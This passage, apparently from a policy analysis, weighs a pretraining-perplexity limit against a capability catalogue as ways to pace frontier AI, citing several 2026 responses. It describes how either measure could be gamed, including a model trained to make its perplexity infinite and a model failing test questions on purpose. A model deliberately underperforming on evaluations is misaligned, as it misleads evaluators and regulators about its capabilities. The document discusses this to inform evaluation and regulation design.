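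Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. According to Lorica's summary of the reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and companies could use the time to look for better training methods. Lorica also gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. These look like scores on Epoch AI's index, where that 22-point difference is larger than the 20 points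 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The omission would have mattered in practice. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, which was larger, but apparently none of the reasoning models OpenAI released in that period.

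Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, explain that a company could game the measure by training a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would then give the first Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would look incapable. An auditor would notice this trick, but subtler versions might be hard to distinguish from ordinary design choices. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also share the concern that companies could save up better training methods under the limit and catch up quickly if someone lifted or broke it. They still support the proposal as part of a wider set of limits, because it would slow development and the parties could improve the standard over time.

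Some of these objections also apply to a catalogue such as ADeLe:

| Objection to a perplexity limit | Does it apply to a catalogue? |
|---|---|
| It ignores reinforcement learning | No; evaluators test the finished model |
| Developers split text into pieces differently and use different data, so scores are hard to compare | Partly; all models can take the same test, but tools and scaffolds differ |
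| It isn't tied to evaluations that people can act on | Partly; a profile shows specific abilities, but not how much harm they could do |
| Nobody knows how low the score can go | A similar problem; scores beyond the hardest items are extrapolated |
| Companies can game it | Yes; a model can fail questions on purpose |
| Companies can save up better training methods | Yes, if the law uses the catalogue to cap capabilities |
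| The proposal names nobody to judge compliance | Yes, until the law names an evaluator |

A catalogue clearly does better on the first objection, which is the most damaging, but the difference is smaller on gaming. Inspecting a training run may reveal a manipulated loss, while deliberate failure on a test can look like ordinary inability. For both measures, evaluators would need access to the model and its training as well as the final score.

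Perplexity has the advantage of being available earlier than a catalogue score for the finished model. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. A regulator could use a low loss to trigger an early warning and a round of testing, much as the AI Act now uses training compute, and base the legal classification on the later capability results.

A perplexity limit would need a version number too. A model with a loss of 0.8 on one collection of text might have a loss of 0.9 on another, and the way a model splits text into pieces can also change the figure. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the companies. But once models had trained on that text or copies of it, their losses would fall without any gain in ability, and the third party would have to replace the dataset and convert the limit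 to fit the new one.
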